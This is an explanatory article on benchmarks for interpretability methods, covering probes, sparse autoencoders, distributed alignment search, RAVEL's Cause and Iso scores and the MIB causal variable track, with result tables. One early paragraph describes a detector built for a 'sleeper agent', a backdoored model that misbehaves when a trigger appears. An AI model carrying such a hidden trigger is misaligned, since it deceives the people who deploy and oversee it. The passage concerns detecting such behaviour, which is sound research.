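# Benchmarks for interpretability methods: attribute isolation, instruction following, neuron description and circuits

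## What a test of an interpretability method has to show

An interpretability method is a procedure for finding out what the internal parts of a neural network represent or do. A benchmark fixes the models, the inputs and the scoring rule in advance, so that researchers can compare methods on the same task. Without one, researchers tend to score each new method by criteria chosen for that method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize hand-picked examples, missing baselines and explanations that persuade readers without matching what the network does.

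### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Each number in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer adds its output to the activation it received, so the activation at layer 10 is the token's initial representation plus the outputs of the first ten layers. The main components of a layer are attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each position separately.

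Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Only two directions in a plane can stand at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. A model can give each concept its own direction and tolerate a little interference, and each neuron then has a share in many concepts. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic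 neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to go round. There is also a plainer reason. In the running sum that passes from layer to layer, nothing in the arithmetic singles out the individual coordinates, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one of them. (Inside an MLP a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives those neurons a better claim to meaning.)

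Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is any part of an activation (a neuron, a direction or a subspace spanned by several directions) that is hypothesized to represent one concept. A featurizer is a function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, in the hope that features will be easier to find there.

### The methods under test

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples suggests that the property can be recovered from the activation, but a flexible probe can also do well by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same probe on random labels and subtracted that accuracy from its accuracy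 on the real task. Barez and colleagues recommend this check.

Difference-in-means finds a direction without training, by subtracting the average activation over inputs that lack a concept from the average over inputs that contain it. Projecting new activations onto this direction gives a detector for the concept. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaves when a trigger appears in its prompt. Its direction came from prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Adding a direction to a model's activations during generation is one form of steering, which means changing behaviour by altering activations. RealControlBench measures whether steering can make a model obey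 an instruction that its prompt does not contain.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which leaves a long list of strengths h. The decoder multiplies h by the dictionary, adds a constant and produces a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

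‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with weight λ, penalises the total strength in use, so that most strengths end up at zero. A dictionary entry together with its strength is a latent. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* gives a sense of the scale: a layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 latents. Since training involves no concept labels, someone has to work out afterwards what each latent stands for, and Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the dictionary may not contain the concept a researcher wants at all. SAEBench compares SAEs on practical tasks as well as on reconstruction.

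A neuron description is a sentence about what a neuron or latent responds to or causes. People used to write these by hand, which does not scale. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI called the results imperfect.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for performing a task. For example, a model should continue the sequence A B C A B with C. Barez and colleagues recount how Elhage and colleagues (2021) studied a two-layer model without MLPs and found an attention head that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. When the model reaches the second B, a later head uses that information to find C and make it more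 likely as the next token. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing each outside component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

An activation can hold information that the rest of the network does not use, and the same thing happens in brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

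*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns their sum. It has three hidden neurons: neuron 1 computes x + y, neuron 2 computes x + y + z, and neuron 3 holds z. The output is a weighted sum of the three neurons, with weights 0, 1 and 0, so neuron 1 has no effect on it. A probe on neuron 1 still recovers x + y perfectly for every input, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

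An interchange intervention shows this. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), while setting a feature to the value it takes on a second, counterfactual input, say (4, 5, 6). Doing this to neuron 1 changes its value from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6. If the network used neuron 1 as the sum of the first two numbers, the output would change to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

If we change the output weights to 1, 0 and 1, the network still returns the same sums on every input, and the probe on neuron 1 is exactly as accurate, but the swap now produces 12. A single swap can therefore distinguish the two networks, while ordinary testing and the probe cannot. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, whose output matches the hypothesis's prediction.

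Swapping the values of single neurons is of little use when a concept lies along a direction that spans several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) for that case. Its example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network's two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees. It adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. If neuron 1 carried the first input, then running the network on (0, 1) with neuron 1 set to its value on (1, 1) would change the answer from "false" to "true". But neuron 1 takes the value 0.60, the result is −0.26, and the answer stays "false". The answer does change to "true" if the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate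 and rotates back.

The right rotation is easy to see in a toy example this small, but in a real model DAS has to learn it. The researcher writes down a hypothesised algorithm, and DAS adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swaps in the chosen subspace change the output as the algorithm predicts. DAS therefore needs supervision that an SAE doesn't, and researchers can use it to search only for variables that someone has already thought of.

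### The missing answer key

A benchmark for image classifiers can use labeled photographs, but interpretability has no equivalent. Engineers specify the learning procedure, and training then determines what the network learns, so nobody has a correct account, or ground truth, of what the parts of a trained network do.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to a set whose members no available experiment can separate. They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetic, that a magnet can tell apart but looking and weighing cannot. They also discuss a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes refusal, then the intervention works on the prompts in the test. Neither result establishes that the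 researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak.

A score is hard to interpret when the range of possible scores is unknown. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that the best and worst possible values of their circuit metrics are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. A middling score might therefore mean that the method is weak, or that no small circuit in the network performs the task.

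Benchmarks use one or more of three substitutes for an answer key: the behaviour that a hypothesis predicts under an intervention, a system built with a known rule, and a judge's rating.

### Behaviour predicted under an intervention

In the adding network example, a hypothesis about the network's internals predicts an output, 12, before the experiment is run, and the experiment tests whether the network produces it. RAVEL scores methods in this way on single attributes of an entity, and the causal variable track that Mueller and colleagues designed scores them on the steps of a hypothesised algorithm.

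A correct prediction can still come from the wrong variable. In the 2023 DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. They hypothesized that the model computes a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Although DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%, closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words and no separate encoding of the relation between them.

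Barez and colleagues report a finding by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a complex enough mapping between network and hypothesis can align even a randomly initialised network with the algorithm of interest. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence for the hypothesis when the featurizer is simple, such as a rotation, and when the score comes from inputs not used for fitting.

Interventions also disturb the system under study. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues warn that the measured effect therefore includes the rest of the system's response. A small effect is thus weak evidence that a part does nothing. Replacing everything outside a circuit disturbs the model more, because the circuit then runs under conditions it does not normally encounter. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects circuit scores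 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and found that, across four discovery methods, a standard faithfulness score ranked the candidate circuit with the worse behaviour as the better one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

### A system built with a known rule

Researchers who build the test system themselves know the correct answer and can check a method's output against it. In FIND, methods describe functions whose rules the benchmark's makers wrote. The experiments in *Pando* (2026) use language models that follow a known decision tree. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they can check directly which of the circuit's connections a method finds and which others it wrongly includes.

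Success on such a test may not carry over to networks that nobody designed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, describes polysemantic neurons and superposition as likely to generalise to real models, but treats this as much less certain for the geometry and learning dynamics it reports.

Knowing the rule a system follows does not necessarily reveal how it works inside. The two adding networks follow the same rule, but neuron 1 matters in only one of them. The answer key in *Pando* is a decision tree that describes the model's behaviour, so the benchmark scores a method by how much it improves predictions of that behaviour on new inputs, compared with questioning the model from outside. This is useful to measure, but a method could score well while being wrong about where in the model the computation happens.

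### A judge's rating

Some outcomes have no single right answer. Steered replies vary in how much of a concept they contain and how well they still answer the question. AxBench uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, to decide whether a reply does enough of both. The judge is given only the text, so a high rating shows that the intervention produced the desired kind of reply, but the model may represent the concept quite differently without steering.

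Language models also help to score neuron descriptions, and the weaknesses of this scoring are better documented. In simulation scoring, a model uses the description to guess the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers all the text that activates the latent but also much that doesn't, and simulation scoring penalizes this kind of error only lightly. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automatic description scores can be high even for random structure.

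*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It tested whether a neuron activates on all and only the text its description picks out, and whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept described. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of that kind.

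## RAVEL, a test of changing one attribute and leaving the rest

When a language model reads "Paris", the activation at that token holds many facts about the city, including its country, its continent and the language people speak there. A method that has found the feature for one of these facts should be able to change that fact without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), introduced a benchmark that tests whether methods can do this. In the benchmark's terms, Paris is an entity, "continent" is one of its attributes, and "Europe" is the value of that attribute.

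### The same swap on two prompts

Suppose a method picks out a subspace of the activation as the "continent" feature. The experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the feature's value at "Tokyo". The model would normally complete the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", with "Europe". While the model processes this prompt, the experimenter sets the feature at "Paris" to Tokyo's value and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If the model now completes the prompt with "Asia", the feature has some influence on which continent the model gives.

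This is weak evidence by itself, because replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo could also produce "Asia". The experimenter therefore repeats the swap on "People in Paris speak". If the feature carries only the continent, the model still outputs "French". If the model outputs "Japanese", the swap has changed the language too, so the feature carries more than the continent, perhaps the identity of the city.

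### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL has five types of entity and 23 attributes, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
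| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Huang and colleagues chose the attributes partly because they depend on one another to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone allows a good guess at its country. Its latitude and longitude are largely unrelated, but both are numbers of the same kind.

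An attribute prompt mentions an entity and leaves the value of one attribute for the model to fill in. Some are sentences, and others imitate a database record that names the city and ends with the word "continent". An entity prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity but doesn't call for any of the attributes. The base prompt is always an attribute prompt, because the model has to give an answer that can be right or wrong. The counterfactual prompt can be either kind.

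RAVEL splits its data 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets in two ways. The Entity split divides the entities and keeps the same templates, so the test set has new cities in familiar wording. The Context split divides the templates and keeps the same entities.

The difference matters because a method can memorise entities. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. On the Context split, the probes were almost perfectly accurate for every attribute. On new entities, their accuracy was 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year.

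A failed swap is weak evidence about a method if the model could not recall the fact in the first place. RAVEL therefore keeps the entities and templates on which the model under study is most accurate. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, and the model completed between 94.3% and 97.1% of the prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. Because the selection is made separately for each model, RAVEL scores for different models come from slightly different tests.

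### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let E be the base entity (Paris) and E′ the counterfactual one (Tokyo). Write A(E) for the value of attribute A for entity E, and x_A for a prompt about attribute A of E. A method proposes a feature for A, and the experimenter swaps in the value that this feature takes on a prompt mentioning E′. With k attributes for the entity type, the scores are:

Cause(A) = P[ output on x_A after the swap = A(E′) ]

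Iso(A) = (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{B ≠ A} P[ output on x_B after the swap = B(E) ]

Disentangle(A) = ½ · (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the counterfactual value. Iso (isolation) is the share of swaps that leave another attribute at its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The score for an entity type is the average Disentangle score over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

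Results for the country attribute of cities in the Entity split show why both Cause and Iso are necessary. DAS had a Cause score of 83.8% and an Iso score of 30.1%, so it usually changed the country but usually changed something else as well. A version of DAS with extra training for isolation had a lower Cause score, 65.6%, but its Iso score was 82.7%. This raised its Disentangle score to 74.2%, compared with 57.0% for DAS.

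### Eight methods on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a feature. For each one, they swapped activations at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. The scores are Disentangle percentages.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | swaps the whole activation, whatever the attribute | 40.5 | 39.5 |
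| Principal component analysis (PCA) | finds the directions along which activations vary most; a classifier picks those that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | learns 16,384 latents; a classifier picks those that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) | finds a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict | 48.8 | 50.9 |
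| Differential binary masking (DBM) | learns from swaps which neurons to exchange | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | learns from swaps which subspace to exchange | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DBM | DBM with training for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | DAS with training for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods that learn from swaps did best, and the methods that learn without labels did worst. This is partly because DAS and DBM train on the outcome that Cause measures, and their multi-task versions train on the outcomes behind both scores. Testing on held-out entities or templates guards against memorising but doesn't remove that advantage. The comparison is still useful to someone who can list the attributes in advance and generate training pairs for them. The SAE row is more relevant to someone who wants to discover what a model represents.

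That row covers one SAE design and one way of choosing latents. The latents also fail in different ways for different attributes. On new cities, those selected for "country" had a Cause of 70.0% and an Iso of 40.4%, while those selected for "language" had a Cause of 5.0%. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a swap through it changes the activation even where the latents stay the same. Huang and colleagues note this caveat because the other methods can convert an activation to their coordinates and back without loss.

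PCA scores close to the full swap because it swaps nearly the whole activation. For most attributes, its best score came from the largest feature tested. With the other methods too, larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so choosing a feature's size means balancing failures to change the target attribute against unwanted changes to other attributes. MDAS did well with features that used only about 4% of the activation's dimensions.

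### Training for isolation

Ordinary DAS trains only for the change in the target attribute, so nothing discourages it from moving the other attributes as well. Huang and colleagues introduced the multi-task version to fix this. Its loss is

L(A) = CE(output on x_A, A(E′)) + (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{B ≠ A} CE(output on x_B, B(E))

where every output comes from the model after the swap. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the desired answer. The first term penalises the subspace if Paris fails to take on Tokyo's continent. The sum penalises it if Paris loses its own language, country or timezone in the process.

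On new cities, this raised average Iso from 51.3% to 89.8% and lowered average Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. The change is clearest for continent and timezone. Swapping the continent feature that DAS found also changed the timezone 62% of the time, while MDAS kept such side effects small. Some of this entanglement comes from the answer format, since most timezone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent.

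Even MDAS did not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and these pairs were difficult for all five methods that use labels. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated. For the country feature, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing a method only at an early layer would understate how well it works.

### What an intervention that does nothing would score

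Suppose a method returns a feature that has no effect on the model. The model still places Paris in Europe, so Cause is close to 0. Its answers about Paris's other attributes don't change either, so Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy, which is close to 1. The Disentangle score is therefore about 50%. With Llama2-7B's accuracies on the selected prompts, it would be between 47% and 49%.

The main results table has no such row, but the appendix contains several features that come very close to doing nothing. All of these are from the Entity split:

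| Method and attribute | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM, size of an object | 2.0 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| DBM, birth year of a laureate | 0.3 | 98.6 | 49.5 |
| SAE, size of an object | 3.0 | 95.0 | 49.0 |
| SAE, language of a city | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 |

A feature that changes every attribute can also get a Disentangle score of about 50%. If a swap turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect, Cause would be 100% and Iso close to 0. PCA on verbs resembles this case, with a Cause of 78.6% and an Iso of 4.0%.

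The score exceeds 50% exactly when Cause is greater than 100% minus Iso, that is, when the swap changes the target correctly more often than it spoils another attribute. By that standard, the full swap, PCA and the SAE did no better than leaving the model alone on either split, and neither did RLAP on new entities or DBM on new templates. Their features may still be related to the attribute, as the SAE's country latents are, but averaged over the benchmark, these methods spoiled other attributes at least as often as they changed the target correctly.

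MDAS, at the top of the table, scored 60.1% on new entities, about a fifth of the way from 50% to a perfect score, and 65.6% on new templates, a little under a third of the way.

Training for isolation can push a method towards doing nothing, as it did with verbs. For the past tense of new verbs, DAS had a Cause of 92.0% and an Iso of 11.9%, while MDAS had a Cause of 1.2% and an Iso of 88.4%. MDAS had almost stopped changing the past tense, but its average Disentangle score on new verbs was 49.5%, not far below the 51.8% of ordinary DAS. Someone who saw only the Disentangle scores would mistake this failure for a small loss of quality.

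The reduced version of RAVEL inside MIB has the same problem, with half its test pairs concerning the target attribute. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) found that swapping a randomly chosen subspace scored between 50% and 62% on this version when averaged over layers, more than swapping the whole activation. Scores were highest for the continent attribute, probably because two cities often share a continent, in which case an unchanged answer is correct.

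### A language feature that works within English and within Spanish

In May 2026, Li, Tan and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which examined one MDAS feature closely. They trained MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model. They used layer 14, which had looked most promising in a preliminary search, and gave the method five training pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. On held-out data the feature's IIA was 14.3%, so the swap produced the predicted language only about one time in seven.

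To find out where it worked, they ran swaps between all pairs of cities in the test set, using prompts that were identical except for the city. They linked two cities only if the swap succeeded in both directions, so that Paris took on Madrid's language and Madrid took on Paris's. Only about 10% of pairs passed. They then searched for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked and found two, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other almost entirely of Spanish-speaking ones. IIA was around 98% within each group and very low among the remaining cities, which had a mixture of languages.

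Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the target only by "collapsing the target representation". The subspace distinguishes a few large language groups but has lost the detail needed to replace one language with another. Even the 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because if both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" with or without the swap, and a feature with no effect would also pass. The feature mostly failed on swaps between different languages, which are the informative ones.

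The grouping procedure has some independent support. Li and colleagues also applied it to a task in which a model must recall who did what from a list of ten items. Earlier researchers had found by hand that a hypothesis about the role of list position held near both ends of the list but failed in the middle. The procedure recovered that pattern using only the swaps.

A feature can do this badly and still get a respectable Disentangle score. If its Cause score were 14.3% and it left other attributes unchanged 90% of the time, its Disentangle score would be 52%. IIA on language prompts gives no credit for leaving the country or continent unchanged, so a feature that changes nothing can't get 50% on it, as it could on Disentangle. Linking two cities is stricter still, because the change must succeed in both directions. If each direction succeeded half the time, independently of the other, only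 a quarter of the pairs would be linked.

The result covers one attribute, one model and one layer, and language is an especially hard attribute to isolate. MDAS had to change a city's language while preserving its country, and language and country were one of the two attribute pairs that had stayed entangled in Llama2-7B. If Llama-3.1-8B computes the language from the country, no subspace could do both, and minimizing the loss would favor meeting only one of the two objectives.

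### Letting the method choose the tokens

The original experiments always made the swap at the last token of the entity's name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction by training a second transformer to select where to intervene. This transformer takes as input a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on both prompts. It then pairs tokens between the prompts and adapts a subspace to the attribute. On Llama3-8B, the strongest version scored 84.7%, against 76.0% for MDAS. In the one case they compared, training it took about 2.4 times as much computation per epoch as training MDAS.

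A method this flexible can score well without interpreting anything. If the second network has access to the part of the base prompt that indicates the attribute, it can swap in the counterfactual city when that attribute is the target and do nothing otherwise. Its Cause and Iso scores would both be excellent, even though it would not have separated any attribute from the rest. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the base prompt from the second network.

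The network also tended to spread an intervention over many tokens. Three versions with different penalties for this spreading all scored about 94% when they could blend activations from several tokens. When each token could pair with at most one other, the version with an excessive penalty failed completely, and the version with no penalty also performed poorly.

The 84.7% came from a version that could read from one token position and write to another. For three-token city names, it usually read the attribute at the last token of the counterfactual name and wrote it at the second-last token of the base name. This is odd if the aim is to find where the model stores the attribute, because reading and writing should then use the same position. A version that had to treat both prompts alike scored 76.9%, barely above MDAS.

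Nearly all of the gap between the two versions' averages comes from verbs, where the Disentangle score fell from 96.0% to 62.6%. On cities, the constrained version scored slightly higher than the free one (83.9% against 82.4%), and both did far better than MDAS, which scored 66.9%. So for cities, the improvement over MDAS doesn't depend on reading and writing in different places.

The weakest result in the same set should also be read against the 50% baseline. Sun and colleagues trained one constrained network on all five entity types together, and it changed the target attribute only 12% of the time on average. Its Disentangle score was still 54.8%, because its Iso was 97.6%.

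Other researchers have kept trying to beat DAS on RAVEL data. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report results on the reduced version of RAVEL in MIB. Two featurizers that used a nonlinear step in training averaged 70% to 84% on Llama-3.1, compared with 58% to 75% for DAS. They add that Sutter and colleagues' warning about complex mappings applies here. Researchers also use RAVEL to test SAEs, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Cause score of about 0.6 and an Iso score of about 0.65 for a newer design.

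### From attributes to categories

The Cause and Iso scores can also test how a model represents categories. An ontology is a formal scheme of classes and the relations between them. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) adapted the scores to two such relations: "instance of", as in "Amsterdam is an instance of a city", and "subclass of", which links a class to a broader one. In one example, the base entity is Amsterdam and the counterfactual entity is Australia. After the swap, the model should call Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands.

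Many of these questions have more than one right answer, so the benchmark accepts any answer from a set. It also keeps only prompts that the model already answers correctly and pairs entities of different classes, which puts the score for doing nothing at almost exactly 50%. These are the Disentangle scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at the best single layer for each method:

| Method | "Instance of", Entity / Context | "Subclass of", Entity / Context |
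|---|---|---|
| SAE | 41.2 / 37.1 | 39.7 / 42.9 |
| DBM | 42.5 / 39.6 | 43.1 / 44.3 |
| Multi-task DBM | 44.3 / 40.8 | 44.0 / 45.0 |
| DAS | 58.4 / 54.7 | 49.6 / 53.5 |
| MDAS | 59.2 / 58.7 | 51.3 / 54.2 |

The methods ranked in a similar order to 2024, though the model and the kind of knowledge were different. Only DAS and MDAS scored above 50%, and only barely for "subclass of". Success also depended on the class. Airports, currencies and universities were comparatively easy to change without disturbing other information, while loose categories such as "material" and "body of water" were hard.

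Intervening on several neighboring layers at once helped. A DAS feature with 1,024 dimensions at one layer had a Cause of 58.9% and an Iso of 57.9% for "instance of". Spreading the same number of dimensions over four layers lowered Cause to 54.8% but raised Iso to 77.2%. The best four-layer configuration reached a Disentangle score of 66.7%.

### Reading a low isolation score

Iso covers only the attributes on RAVEL's list. For cities, that means five besides the target, so a swap could also change the city's population, climate or mayor without affecting the score. Cause is limited to the same list, so a method can't score higher on RAVEL by discovering a feature that nobody had thought of.

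Another limit is that Huang and colleagues define both scores on the token the model predicts, but many values are longer than one token. "America/Chicago" and "America/Sao_Paulo" differ only after the slash, so a comparison of first tokens could treat the two timezones as the same.

A low Iso score might also reflect correct reasoning by the model. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, and a model that reasoned consistently would change both answers. RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure to isolate the country. Huang and colleagues contrast this with RippleEdits, a benchmark for editing what models know, which takes such consequences into account. The problem is greater for verbs, because it is hard to see why a model would store "escaped" separately from "escapes" when both follow from the verb "escape".

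Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may be inseparable in the model, in which case no method could score 100% on both halves of the test. Their five supervised methods agree on which pairs are hardest, which suggests that some pairs are inseparable. HyperDAS provides similar evidence, since it learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude in another model even though it could select which tokens to intervene on. But these methods all exchange neurons or linear subspaces, and most of them intervened on a single token and a single layer, so they could all fail on pairs that a different kind of method could separate.

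The four-layer experiments show that at least some of the failure to isolate attributes came from the search, because isolation improved by almost 20 points when DAS could work across neighboring layers of the same model. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining entanglement is in the model and how much is due to imprecise methods. A high score on both halves shows that some intervention can separate the attributes, while a low score shows only that this method did not separate them in the part of the model tested.

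## The MIB causal variable track, a test against a hypothesised algorithm

RAVEL's hypothesis is that a model stores several facts about a city and that each one can change without the others. Many tasks instead involve steps that build on one another, and a researcher may want to know whether a model performs a particular step. MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has a track for this. For each task, the benchmark supplies an algorithm that names every intermediate value, and a method has to find the features in the language model that carry one of those values. The experimenter then makes the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and in the model. The score for most tasks is IIA.

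### Carrying the one

The school method for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if their sum is more than 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The variable under test is the carry.

Suppose the base input is 17+25 and the counterfactual is 30+47. In the base, 7+5 is 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 0+7 is 7, so the carry is 0. If the experimenter sets the carry in the base calculation to 0, the ones digit stays at 2, the tens digit becomes 1+2+0 = 3, and the algorithm returns 32.

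The experimenter then runs the language model on "17+25=" while setting the proposed features to the values they take on "30+47=". The pair counts as a success if the model answers 32. An answer of 42 would suggest that setting the features had no effect, and an answer of 77 would suggest that it transferred the whole answer. Since 32 is wrong for both sums, the model is unlikely to produce it unless the swap changed something much like a carry.

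### Answer position and answer letter

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Each position normally has a fixed letter, such as D for the fourth option, so MIB changes the letters to separate the two variables.

Suppose the base question states that salmon meat is pink, asks for its color and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The counterfactual has the same question with the options E gray, Z black, F pink and L white. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer C, the third letter in the base list. Swapping the letter variable should make it answer F. If a swap has no effect, the model still answers D.

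MIB averages over these pairs, as well as pairs that change only the order of the options and pairs that change only the letters. When only the letters change, swapping the position variable should leave the answer at D. A feature that does nothing would therefore score about 33% on position and 0% on the letter.

### Models, fixed pairs and hidden test data

MIB covers four open models: Llama-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. The causal variable track and the separate circuit track both use arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, and indirect object identification, which requires a model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The causal variable track also uses the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL.

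The track leaves out some combinations of model and task. GPT-2 Small, for example, answered only 6% of the color questions correctly, so there is little correct behavior to explain. For the other combinations, Mueller and colleagues drop any example on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual input wrong.

Every input has fixed counterfactuals, so all methods are tested on the same swaps. This is important because the choice of counterfactual partly determines what the test measures. Replacing John with a random third name tests whether the model can distinguish Mary from that name, while exchanging the two names tests whether it can distinguish the giver from the receiver.

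Researchers can develop methods on public training, validation and test sets. For an official score, they upload the featurizer, its inverse and the token positions it applies to, and the benchmark runs them on a private test set. In the indirect object task, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The addition task has 34,400 training examples, but the color question task has only 110, and its test sets have 50 questions each, so small differences in score on that task mean little.

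### Results on Llama-3.1

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with DBM, the learned mask from the RAVEL experiments. They applied the mask to neurons, PCA directions and SAE latents, whereas RAVEL had used a classifier to choose the directions and latents. They also tried swapping the whole activation. Of these methods, only DAS learns the features themselves from the outcomes of swaps.

The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1, with the average over layers first and the value at the best layer second. The letter and position columns are for the color questions.

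| Method | Letter | Position | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 100 | 77 / 91 | 54 / 65 | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |
| Mask on neurons | 86 / 100 | 66 / 73 | 47 / 58 | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Mask on PCA directions | 65 / 99 | 53 / 74 | 37 / 56 | 62 / 74 | 48 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
| Mask on SAE latents | 80 / 99 | 58 / 65 | 38 / 55 | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 |
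| Full activation | 77 / 100 | 46 / 68 | 35 / 45 | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 |

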